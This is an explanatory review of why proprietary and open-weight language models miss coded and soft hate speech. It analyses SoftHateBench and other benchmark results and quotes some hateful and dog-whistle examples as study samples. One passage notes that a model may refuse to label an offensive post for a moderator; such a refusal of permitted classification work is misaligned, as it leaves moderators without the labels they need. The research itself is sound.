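# Why proprietary and open-source language models miss coded hate speech despite safety alignment

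## What is coded hate speech, and how does a language model come to judge it?

Hate speech attacks, demeans or threatens people because they belong to a group, such as a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual minority. Coded hate speech conveys the same hostility through substitute terms, allusion or insinuation, so the words alone look harmless. Online platforms have long used software to find hateful posts, and many now use large language models for part of this work. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, follow instructions and sort documents. They usually catch slurs and threats but miss a good deal of coded hostility, even after extensive training to behave safely. Researchers have offered several competing explanations for this.

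Any explanation of coded hate speech depends on what counts as hate, and *The fight against digital hate speech* points out that no universally accepted and legally binding definition exists. The Council of Europe's non-binding 1997 definition covers expression that serves to "spread, incite, promote or justify" hatred based on intolerance. Because it includes "justify", the definition can cover polite speech that contains no insults.

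### Explicit, coded and soft hate speech

Explicit hate speech expresses hostility openly, through slurs, threats or direct insults. The clearest example is "I hate" followed by the name of a group, a phrase some researchers searched for when collecting hateful posts.

Researchers usually call coded hate speech "implicit hate speech". *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution, that disparages a protected group or conveys prejudice against it. The paper's dataset, which later studies commonly use, consists of Twitter posts by American hate groups and their followers. One post reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". The post contains no insult, but given the group it came from, it accuses Disney of hiring only foreigners and, by extension, only people who are not white.

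"Coded" means nearly the same as "implicit", but emphasizes words that look innocent by themselves. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes TikTok commenters who used a taco emoji for Hispanic people, and others who explained to newcomers how to use such signs correctly.

A dog whistle is a coded expression with an innocent public meaning and a hostile one for those who know the code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". Most listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, while a few hear "Jewish". Insiders work out the hidden meaning by combining the literal message with the kind of person the speaker is signalling to be. Outsiders get only the literal message, so the speaker can deny having meant anything else. Some dog whistles only signal membership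 of the in-group. Others add a hostile meaning, either by standing in for a group's name or by naming a policy or value, as "law and order" has done in American politics.

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English dog whistles, most of them American, and expect the list to go out of date. "Willie Horton", the name of a Black man convicted of murder, worked as a racial appeal in a 1988 presidential campaign advertisement. It stopped working soon after critics publicly called the advertisement racist.

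Soft hate speech appeals to shared values such as safety or tradition to lead the reader to a hostile conclusion that it does not state. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) illustrates this with two claims: groups that increase crime harm the community, and a certain group increases crime in our town. The reader is left to conclude that the group should go. Neither claim contains a coded word, so knowing all 340 dog whistles would not help someone recognise the hostility.

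Researchers define these classes differently. Su and colleagues group irony, euphemism and coded terms with slurs as "hard" hate speech and reserve "soft" for reasoned argument. Discourse scholars use "soft" far more broadly. In *Zooming in on the study of soft hate speech*, Serafis and Assimakopoulos (2024) apply it to every implicit, covert or indirect form. The Disney post would therefore be hard hate speech under Su and colleagues' scheme but soft under Serafis and Assimakopoulos's.

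Researchers do not agree on how to subdivide implicit hate. ElSherief and colleagues use six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, object that this list has no single criterion. The objection seems fair, since irony is a manner of speaking and grievance is a subject. They sort by rhetorical device instead (irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation, idiom) and acknowledge that sociolinguists have reached no common view. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) defines coded hate by two features, a method of hiding the meaning and a cover that lets the speaker deny it.

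Some sentences labeled implicit would seem explicit to a lay reader. ElSherief and colleagues label "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as implicit hate, although it states both its target and its demand. Wei and colleagues classify the mocking comparison of overweight women to animals as metaphor, and therefore as implicit, though many people would see it as a direct insult. Part of a detector's score on "implicit" hate can therefore come from sentences whose meaning is barely hidden.

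Human judges also disagree. Three crowd workers labelled each post in *Latent Hatred* as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two agreed on 95.3% of posts, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, about 16% of the implicit-hate tweets needed a further round of adjudication, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. Annotators disagreed about cultural and historical references mainly because some recognised the allusion and others did not. With sarcasm, they disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely critical. More knowledge would help with the allusions, but it would not resolve the disagreements over sarcasm.

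### How developers make a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word or word fragment. Much of what the model learns about language and the world comes from this stage. That can include hateful codes, because dog whistles may appear in the training text, as Mendelsohn and colleagues note.

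A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. To change this, developers train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good reply, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full training sequence for one openly documented family of models: pretraining, two further stages on selected data and longer documents, supervised tuning on example replies, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses most of that recipe, with 2.1 million examples in the instruction stage and 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply in the preference stage. Chat, mathematics and logic puzzles make up large parts of the instruction set. CoCoNot, a safety dataset about when a model should not comply, supplies 10,957 examples, or about half a percent.

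Safety alignment is training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It can use the same kinds of data as the earlier training stages, plus feedback on the model's own replies. With human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. With AI feedback, another model compares them, usually using written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution" of such principles, and OpenAI maintains a long specification with examples of good and bad replies, as *SpecEval* (2025) describes.

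Reinforcement learning is a common way to turn such judgments into behaviour. The model produces replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model has no correct reply to copy, so what it learns depends on what the score measures.

An open-weight model, often called open-source, has parameters that anyone can download. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's service, so outside researchers can test its answers but cannot freely inspect or retrain its parameters.

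### Refusing to write hate and recognising it

Safety alignment mostly concerns how a model should answer its user, whereas a moderator needs a correct label on a text that a third party wrote. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) treats the two separately. One rule forbids the model to generate hateful content about protected groups, so it should decline a request for reasons to put the members of a religion into camps. Another rule requires it to comply when a user supplies such a text and wants it translated, summarised or classified, and lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate purposes.

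A model's refusal to write hateful text is poor evidence that it can recognise coded hate speech. A request for hateful text usually makes its purpose plain, but a coded post hides its purpose, so the model has to work out what the writer meant before it can apply any rule about hate. A model may also refuse to label a post because the post is offensive. This fails the moderator who needed the label, but it does not show that the model missed the hostility.

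Research on models' internal workings suggests the same. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model's internal state toward refusal tends to produce refusals without changing its judgment of whether the request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, finds that refusal is largely separate from moral judgment in open-weight models, though less clearly in some than in others. Both experiments deal with how models handle requests. They make it plausible that refusing is similarly separate from labelling hate speech, but they do not measure this.

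A model's judgment also depends on how broadly it defines hate speech. Mendelsohn and colleagues quote an American politician who spoke in 2014 of men "in our inner cities" not working. Many people took the remark to be about a place, while others heard a stereotype of Black men. Suppose two models both detect the stereotype, but one labels the remark hateful and the other calls it objectionable but permissible. The second model recognized the stereotype but applied a narrower definition of hate speech. If the test's annotators used a broader one, the test will still count the model's answer as an error.

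### Three ways to use a model as a moderator

The quickest method is to prompt a general instruction-tuned model to label posts. A zero-shot system prompt gives standing instructions that describe the labelling task without labelled examples. It may contain a full content policy or very little. Wei and colleagues put the whole question in a single user message: "Please determine if [s] is (A) implicit hate speech or (B) neutral speech", where [s] is the post. A "few-shot" prompt adds a few labelled examples. The operator can also have the model write out intermediate steps before its verdict, which is called reasoning before the label or chain of thought. Changing the policy takes only a new prompt, but running a large model on every post is slow and expensive.

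A guard model is a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard, which checks both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, and accepts a written policy as part of its input. It is best suited to conversations with an AI system, where abuse often takes the form of attempts to manipulate the model. Kath and colleagues report that detectors trained on social-media comments do poorly on that kind of abuse. Guard models may well have some trouble with posts that people write to one another.

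The oldest of the three methods is to fine-tune a model on posts that people have labelled. Many such detectors build on BERT, a relatively small language model that Google released in 2018, though developers can fine-tune larger models in the same way. Fine-tuned detectors cost little to run and learn the exact categories of their training data. They also have the same gaps as that data, so when a new code appears, someone has to label examples and train the detector again. Because the volume of posts is the main constraint on a large platform, Kath and colleagues describe systems in which small models process most posts and send the ambiguous ones to a large model. The large model never receives a coded post that the small one has confidently judged harmless.

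Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the labelling task itself. The simplest version uses an accuracy-only reward, which depends only on whether the final label is right.

### Measuring success

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful and 900 are harmless. A model flags 150 posts as hateful, 60 of them correctly.

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of hateful posts that the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
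- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 60 of 150, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- F1 combines detection rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48.

Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, is 87% here. A filter that flags nothing would reach 90%, so researchers seldom rely on accuracy when hateful posts are rare.

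The detection rate has the opposite weakness, as a comparison with two filters that do not read the posts makes clear.

| | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

A filter that flags every post has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because it flags all the harmless posts too. Language models can also flag too much, though to a lesser degree. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison in which older chat models trained with human feedback, including GPT-3.5, tended to label too much as abusive, while models with instruction tuning alone labelled too little. A high detection rate may therefore mean that a model is better at recognising hostility or just that it flags more readily, and telling which requires results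 on harmless posts. Su and colleagues report only the detection rate in their main results, a limitation they acknowledge.

F1 penalises indiscriminate flagging more heavily when fewer of the posts are hateful. Wei and colleagues use three datasets, including ToxiCN, a Chinese collection, and ISHate, an English one. About half the ToxiCN items they use are implicit hate, so a filter that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.67 for the hateful class. Implicit hate makes up only 1,238 of ISHate's 19,107 items, so the same filter would score 0.12 there. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be worse than flagging everything on ToxiCN but much better than doing so on ISHate.

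## How much coded hate do the models miss, and how far can the figures be trusted?

SoftHateBench, a test set from early 2026 by Su and colleagues, contains four versions of each hostile opinion, one fairly open and three softer. Twelve detection systems caught 76.8% of the open versions on average, but only 21.2% of the softest. Models miss far more hostility when it is polite, but these two figures exaggerate the difference. Su and colleagues chose the items in a way that widened the gap, and their human readers could not infer a hostile opinion from about a third of the softest texts sampled.

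### One opinion in four versions

Su and colleagues began with about 266,000 posts from six public datasets, including *Latent Hatred*, and narrowed them down to 4,745 hateful ones, which they call the hard tier. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identified the hostile opinion in each post and the group it targeted. The same model then wrote three softer versions:

- The argument version makes two reasonable-sounding claims that lead toward the opinion. It still names the group.
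- The coded-name version makes the same argument but refers to the group by a vaguer expression.
- The insinuation version is a casual social-media post that does not name the group and denies any ill will.

In one hard post, for instance, the writer threatens to burn a Muslim woman's headscarf. In the argument version, the writer says that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and that secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. Many readers would take this for a one-sided comment on policy. In the insinuation version, the writer finds it "telling" that certain religious garments keep getting banned.

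The full set has 18,980 items covering 28 groups. Su and colleagues gave the six general instruction-tuned models the same short instructions and asked each for a one-word verdict. The table shows detection rates for these six, for three guard models, and for all twelve systems together. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Hard | Argument | Coded name | Insinuation |
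|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma3-4B (Google) | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B (Meta) | 94.8% | 64.6% | 40.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (guard, Google) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
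| LlamaGuard3-1B (guard, Meta) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (guard, Alibaba) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Mean of all twelve systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The other three systems are small BERT-type classifiers, which averaged only 6.8% on insinuations and lower the overall means. The six general models alone averaged 89.8%, 61.0%, 41.3% and 30.1% across the four tiers, so their scores start higher than the overall means and fall further, by almost 60 points.

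Every general model did worse on each soft tier than on the hard one, but the order of difficulty among the soft tiers varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more insinuations than coded names, while GPT-5-mini did equally well on both. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than all three smaller general models on every soft tier, although it reasons before it answers.

Qwen3Guard-4B had the strangest result, catching 27.7% of the arguments when they named the group but 70.8% when a vaguer expression replaced the name. Su and colleagues attribute this to a higher sensitivity to coded references. That may be right, but a model that tends to flag any vague reference to "those people" would produce the same result. Distinguishing these explanations would require harmless texts with equally vague references, and the main test contains no harmless texts. Without them, we also can't tell whether Gemma3-4B, which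 leads on the first three general-model columns, recognises hostility better than GPT-5-mini or just flags more texts.

### Some groups' attackers are easier to catch

Detection also depends on the target. In the argument tier, GPT-5-mini caught 84.7% of the items about gay men and lesbians, 78.3% of those about women, 69.4% of those about men and 64.4% of those about the working class. It caught 20.0% of those about "elites", although it caught 73.3% of the hard posts about them. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 51.0% of the items about gay men and lesbians, 8.5% of those about men and none of those about elites.

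All the percentages that Su and colleagues give for elites are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the group has only about 30 items and that GPT-5-mini probably caught six. With a sample that small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%, a range still well below its rate for the other groups.

A low rate for men or elites may also reflect how hate speech is defined more than missed hostility, since many definitions leave such groups out. One of the four datasets that Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) use in *To Jev or Not?* excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual. A model that applied a similar rule could detect the hostility in an argument against the rich and still not flag it. The same explanation fits Su and colleagues' finding that detection was weakest in politics and socio-economic class, where hostile arguments most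 resemble ordinary policy debate.

Polite wording does not always make detection harder. ShieldGemma-2B caught 42.0% of the hard posts about women and 54.3% of the polite arguments about them, possibly because the arguments always name their target, whereas an abusive post may use slang or just "her".

### How the choice of items widened the gap

The hard tier consists of posts that automatic detectors already catch. After removing duplicates and very short posts, Su and colleagues had 35,084 posts that the source datasets labelled hateful. To guard against mislabelled posts, they ran eleven detectors and kept only the posts that more than seven flagged. This removed over half of the posts, presumably including many that were hateful but hard to detect.

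Six of the twelve systems in the main test appear to have been among those eleven detectors: the three guard models, Qwen3-4B and two of the BERT-type classifiers. Su and colleagues therefore tested half the systems on posts selected partly using those systems' own outputs. At least eight of the eleven detectors flagged each remaining post, so the eleven must average at least 8/11, or 72.7%, on the hard tier, however poor they are at detecting hate in general. The six that went on to the main test averaged 75.3%.

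GPT-5-mini was not one of the eleven, and an outside measurement suggests that its hard-tier score is about right. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with those of human annotators on about 7,800 texts that older language models had written about various groups. The model caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, compared with 91.6% on the hard tier.

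Unlike the hard posts, which detectors had to flag, the soft argument versions had to avoid detection. Two other classifiers, neither among the twelve systems, screened the candidates and rejected those that looked hateful. Annotators then checked that the remaining arguments appeared to follow platform rules.

This kind of selection can create a gap by itself. A detector that flags 60% of hateful texts at random, regardless of wording, would score 100% on a set of texts it had flagged and zero on a set it had missed. A different detector that tends to flag the same texts would show a smaller gap. The effect in SoftHateBench is probably strongest for the BERT-type classifiers, which most resemble the two that screened the soft items.

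The second filter is reasonable for a stress test, because texts that ordinary classifiers catch are no use for testing whether polite argument gets through. But because of the filter, the 43.5% average for arguments is not an estimate of how much soft hate speech a platform would catch. This is less of a problem for the further decline from 43.5% to 21.2%, because all three soft tiers express the same opinions and start from arguments that had already passed the filter.

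Su and colleagues count irony and coded terms as hard, so the hard tier is not purely explicit either. The test therefore compares hostility that most detectors recognise, some of it implicit, with reasoned argument and insinuation. It does not compare explicit with coded hate speech, and it provides little evidence about dog whistles or other established codes, most of which would count as hard.

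DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote every soft item and then had to judge them, and a model might be less likely to flag text it wrote to sound acceptable. DeepSeek-V3.1 did have the lowest detection rate of the six general models on arguments and on coded names. But it also had a fairly low detection rate on the hard posts, which people had written, and GPT-OSS-20B did far worse on insinuations without having written any of them. The results do not settle whether authorship mattered. A second set of soft items written by a different model would settle it, but Su and colleagues report no such set.

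Two other tested models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had a smaller part in the writing. They helped to score the candidate arguments, and the scoring favoured text that was easy for them to predict. They then had the two highest detection rates on arguments, narrowly ahead of GPT-5-mini. It is unclear whether the scoring contributed to those rates.

### What human readers recognised

A model that calls a text safe is not clearly wrong if readers cannot find the hostility in it either. Su and colleagues had three trained annotators check 500 items from each soft tier, and counted an item as valid if at least two of them said a reader could infer a hostile opinion from it. 85.0% of the arguments, 76.0% of the coded-name items and 64.0% of the insinuations were valid. The annotators could identify the target group in nearly all the arguments, but in only 68.0% of the insinuations.

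The decline occurred because annotators had reviewed all 4,745 arguments before they entered the set, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the other two versions afterwards and software chose among the candidates. Even among the reviewed arguments, 15% failed the later check.

Su and colleagues did not report how often models flagged the valid insinuations, but the two percentages limit what that rate could be. If the annotators' 64% holds for the whole set, 640 of every 1,000 insinuations are valid and 360 are not. GPT-5-mini flags 498 of the 1,000.

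- At best, all 498 are valid items. It has then caught 498 of 640, or 78%.
- At worst, it has flagged all 360 invalid items, which leaves 138 valid ones. It has then caught 138 of 640, or 22%.

The same calculation for all three soft tiers gives these ranges for GPT-5-mini:

| Version | Valid items | Reported detection rate | Possible detection rate on valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 85.0% | 70.4% | 65% to 83% |
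| Coded name | 76.0% | 49.4% | 33% to 65% |
| Insinuation | 64.0% | 49.8% | 22% to 78% |

The 64% comes from a sample. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of valid insinuations could be between about 60% and 68%, which widens the last range to 16–83%.

The lower ends of these ranges are unlikely. GPT-5-mini's rate would be 22% only if it flagged every text in which readers saw no hostility and missed most of those in which they did. If it is any more likely to flag the texts that readers found hostile than the others, it catches more than 49.8% of valid insinuations.

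Even by the upper estimates, GPT-5-mini caught no more than 83% of the valid items in any soft tier, compared with 91.6% of the hard posts. Invalid items may account for much of its apparent failure, but they cannot account for the weaker models' results. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 107 of 1,000 insinuations, so it caught at most 17% of the valid ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught at most 38%, and LlamaGuard3-1B caught less than 1%.

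The annotators were also trained for the project and knew what kind of text they were looking at, so an ordinary reader scrolling past the same post might well notice less.

As a third check, on realism, Su and colleagues mixed 155 soft hate posts from X with 155 generated items and asked the annotators which were which. The annotators were right 57.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the generated items look much like real ones. This does not show that models miss both at the same rate, because only the generated items had to get past a classifier to enter the sample.

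### What the models did with harmless texts

A low detection rate would matter less if models could raise it only by flagging harmless texts as well. To test this on a small scale, Su and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write an opposite for each of 500 of the hostile opinions, turning a call to restrict a group, for example, into a call to welcome it. They then generated arguments for these friendly opinions by the same method and tested three models on hateful and harmless items together. GPT-5-mini labelled 72.6% of the items correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS 55.1%.

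These accuracies combine two kinds of error, but it is possible to separate them. If half the items were hateful, then:

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

For GPT-5-mini this puts the detection rate 45.2 points above the false-positive rate. Su and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the harmless class, which was 71.1% for GPT-5-mini. Only two pairs of rates fit both numbers. Either the model flagged about 50% of the hateful items and 5% of the harmless ones, or it flagged about 95% and 50%. The first pair matches its 49.8% on insinuations in the main test. The other two models show the same match:

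| Model | Accuracy | Implied detection rate | Implied false-positive rate | Insinuations caught in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6% | about 50% | about 5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | about 25% | about 0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 55.1% | about 11% | about 0.5% | 10.7% |

The agreement is too close to be a coincidence. The hateful half of this test almost certainly consisted of insinuations, and nearly all the errors were misses. The models could have flagged many more items before false alarms became a problem.

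This also helps narrow the earlier range. If GPT-5-mini flagged invalid insinuations as rarely as it flagged these harmless texts, it would have caught 75% of the valid ones, close to the top of that range. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because an invalid insinuation derives from a hostile opinion and may retain some of its hostility.

The harmless items were easy to tell from hate speech, though, because they argue the opposite position, such as welcoming immigrants. Moderators have more trouble judging someone who wants lower immigration but bears immigrants no ill will, and who may cite the same facts as someone who does. SoftHateBench has no such items, so the low false-positive rates do not show that a model could catch more soft hate speech without also silencing ordinary political argument.

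Su and colleagues compare these figures with a human result. On 500 items, half hateful and half harmless, the annotators' majority vote matched the intended label 85.7% of the time, 13 points above GPT-5-mini. However, the two samples are probably not comparable. Su and colleagues do not state which soft tiers the human sample came from, but it probably included items easier than the insinuations. By the formula above, 85.7% accuracy requires a detection rate of at least 71.4%, and the same annotators had found a hostile opinion in only 64.0% of the insinuations. An even mixture of the three soft tiers would fit well, since 75% of such a mixture would be valid.

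On insinuations alone, annotators who recognised 64% of the hateful items and never mislabelled a harmless one would score 82%. Compared with that score, GPT-5-mini trails human readers by at most about 9 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 by about 20 and GPT-OSS by about 27. This suggests that the best of the three models was not hopelessly behind, though the gaps are estimates because the two studies asked annotators slightly different questions.

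### Results on other datasets

Models do better on implicit hate that people wrote. Su and colleagues ran the same three models on *Latent Hatred*, where GPT-5-mini labelled 81.1% of the posts correctly, GPT-OSS 76.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 76.3%. The dataset's three annotators all agreed on fewer than half the posts, so no model could be expected to score close to 100%. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences with features such as threats, negation and replies to hate, all three models scored above 92%. Both datasets date from 2021, so the models may have seen them in training.

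On rude or openly hostile text, GPT-5-mini flags harmless texts more often than it misses hateful ones, the reverse of the pattern on SoftHateBench. Becker and colleagues found that it flagged 748 texts that people had considered harmless and passed 270 that they had considered hateful. Its false-positive rate was about 18%, compared with 5% on the friendly arguments in SoftHateBench. Different instructions in the two studies may explain part of the gap. Still, GPT-5-mini misses hostility mainly when the tone is calm, and clearly does not under-flag text in general.

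More recent models also flag a lot of rude text that annotators did not consider hateful. Paschalides and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. These figures and the size of the dataset imply false-positive rates of roughly 44% for Luna and 20% for Sol. Annotators had called many of the disputed posts offensive but not hateful, so the disagreement is often about where hate speech begins rather than what the post means.

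Older and smaller models make similar mistakes. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, a 2025 paper, examines benign comments that GPT-4o labelled toxic in three datasets. Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025), in *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, found that models with at most about a billion parameters often mistook "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people" for hate speech, seemingly because it mentions an identity and a political label.

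GPT-6 Sol's most encouraging result is on a dataset called Dynamic. Its annotators wrote texts to fool the hate-speech classifiers of the time, and its definition of hate includes implicit hostility. Paschalides and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.897 for Sol and 0.858 for Luna. They do not report either model's results on the subtle items separately, so strong results on threats and insults could hide weaker results on subtle hate.

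*VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese text, also reports high scores. GPT-5.5 reached a macro-F1 of 97.6% at separating abusive from harmless comments, although many of the harmless ones quoted abuse or argued against it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% and 95.6%. These scores are much higher than those from SoftHateBench partly because Yuan and colleagues did not restrict the abusive comments to implicit ones, and they found comments by searching for topics and telling words, which favours comments that contain such words. A language model also drafted the labels before people corrected them, which may have brought the final labels closer to what models tend to answer.

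GPT-5.5 got at least one other detail wrong, most often the target, in 43% of the comments that it labelled correctly. Its macro-F1 for judging whether a target was stated, implied or absent was only 39.2%. Human annotators agreed less on that question than on the others, so part of this error may come from their labels. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of coded language, reports 84.3% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on its full dataset, using the study's own taxonomy of the ways people encode meaning. On a separate Chinese dataset, the same model reached 64.6% with a different taxonomy.

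Scores are lower on the Persian tweets in *ParsHate*, where leading models for Persian reached an F1 of 79% at detecting hate and a macro-F1 of only 25.5% at identifying its targets. The detection score covers explicit and implicit hate together, so it could hide a weakness on the implicit tweets. The labels that separate the two kinds are also less reliable than the labels for hate overall. Annotator agreement was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

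### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published SoftHateBench results for GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, or any later frontier model. The general models that Su and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most of them are small, so their detection rates don't measure what the best current systems can do.

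The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which tested 19 language models on posts from *Latent Hatred* that were already known to be implicit hate. The models had to sort the posts into the dataset's six categories, such as irony or white grievance. Guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 17 out of 100.

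| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task (2023 result) | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1 |

RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, still beats every newer model here, but it learned from posts that the same annotators had labelled, which helps a lot when the categories overlap as much as these do. Singhal and Joshi (2026) also found that fine-tuning helped in *When Words Wear Masks*, where they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 to name the intentions behind hateful posts and the harm the posts might do. None of the four exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.64 on intentions, compared with 0.90 for the best fine-tuned model, and they typically named more intentions and harms than the annotators had. Models may therefore read too much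 into a post when told it is hateful, even though they miss hateful meaning in polite posts when given no warning.

Sorting posts by type is a different skill from noticing that they are hateful, so these scores are not detection rates. The ranking is still informative. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the GPT-OSS model that Su and colleagues tested, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the successor to DeepSeek-V3.1, both score more than 20 points below Claude Opus 5. If models that are better at telling kinds of implicit hate apart are also better at detecting it, the strongest current models would catch noticeably more soft hate speech than the models in SoftHateBench did. The size of the difference is unknown, but measuring it would only require rerunning the published test, preferably with harmless political arguments added.

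## Does safety alignment, or being proprietary, make a model a better detector?

The proprietary models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested were far better at classifying implicit hate than the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The proprietary models may have had more safety training that improved their detection of hate, or they may be more capable in general. Most published comparisons cannot separate these explanations, because models that differ in alignment or openness usually also differ in size, age and other training.

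### Aligned and "uncensored" models

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily aligned models, which it calls "censored", with "uncensored" models that have had very little safety alignment. The censored models did slightly better, with a strict accuracy of 69.0% against 64.1%, although some people expect uncensored models to judge more objectively because no moral guardrails bias them.

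These accuracy figures do not show whether the censored models caught more hate or raised fewer false alarms. The test covered explicit and implicit hate, and the advantage may differ between the two.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint reported a much larger gap, 78.7% for censored models against 64.1% for uncensored ones. In the later version, the censored figure fell by 9.7 points and the uncensored figure did not change. Neither version's abstract explains why, but new test posts or a new definition of a correct label would probably have changed both figures. A change that affected only the censored group is a more plausible explanation, such as a different set of models or a different way of scoring refusals, which aligned models tend to produce more often. Because two-thirds of the original advantage disappeared in the revision, the remaining third deserves some caution.

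Selvaganapathy and Nasim also gave the models political personas, which are instructions to answer like someone with certain political views. The personas influenced the uncensored models more than the censored ones. A platform would mostly welcome this resistance, but it does not prove good judgment, because personas also have little effect on a model that flags nearly everything. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), small models labeled political tweets as offensive or not, using four political personas in three languages. Google's Gemma3-4B leaned strongly toward "offensive" under every persona, including one that plays down offensiveness.

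Personas also influence ordinary instruction-tuned models. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study that took 400 of the more politically extreme personas from a database of 200,000 and used them to identify hateful content. The personas changed precision and recall in line with their politics but left overall accuracy about the same, so accuracy alone would not reveal the effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), which appears to describe the same research, reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were more sensitive to hate aimed at the persona's own political side.

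Selvaganapathy and Nasim's two groups of models shared some weaknesses. All the models had serious trouble with irony, one of the main problems of coded hate speech, so whatever gave the censored models their advantage did not solve it. Accuracy also varied widely depending on which group of people a post attacked. All the models were overconfident, so their reported certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right. This matters to any platform that sends human reviewers only the posts a model is unsure about.

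Instruction tuning probably contributes to the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense) found that instruction tuning makes a model's confidence less reliable. The chat format makes the overconfidence worse, because models are more confident in their own answer than in an identical answer from a user.

In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim described safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor" that made censored models resist personas. The 2026 version drops that phrase and attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to alignment alone. The newer wording is easier to defend because users interact with the combined result of pretraining, later training, and any instructions and filters the operator has added.

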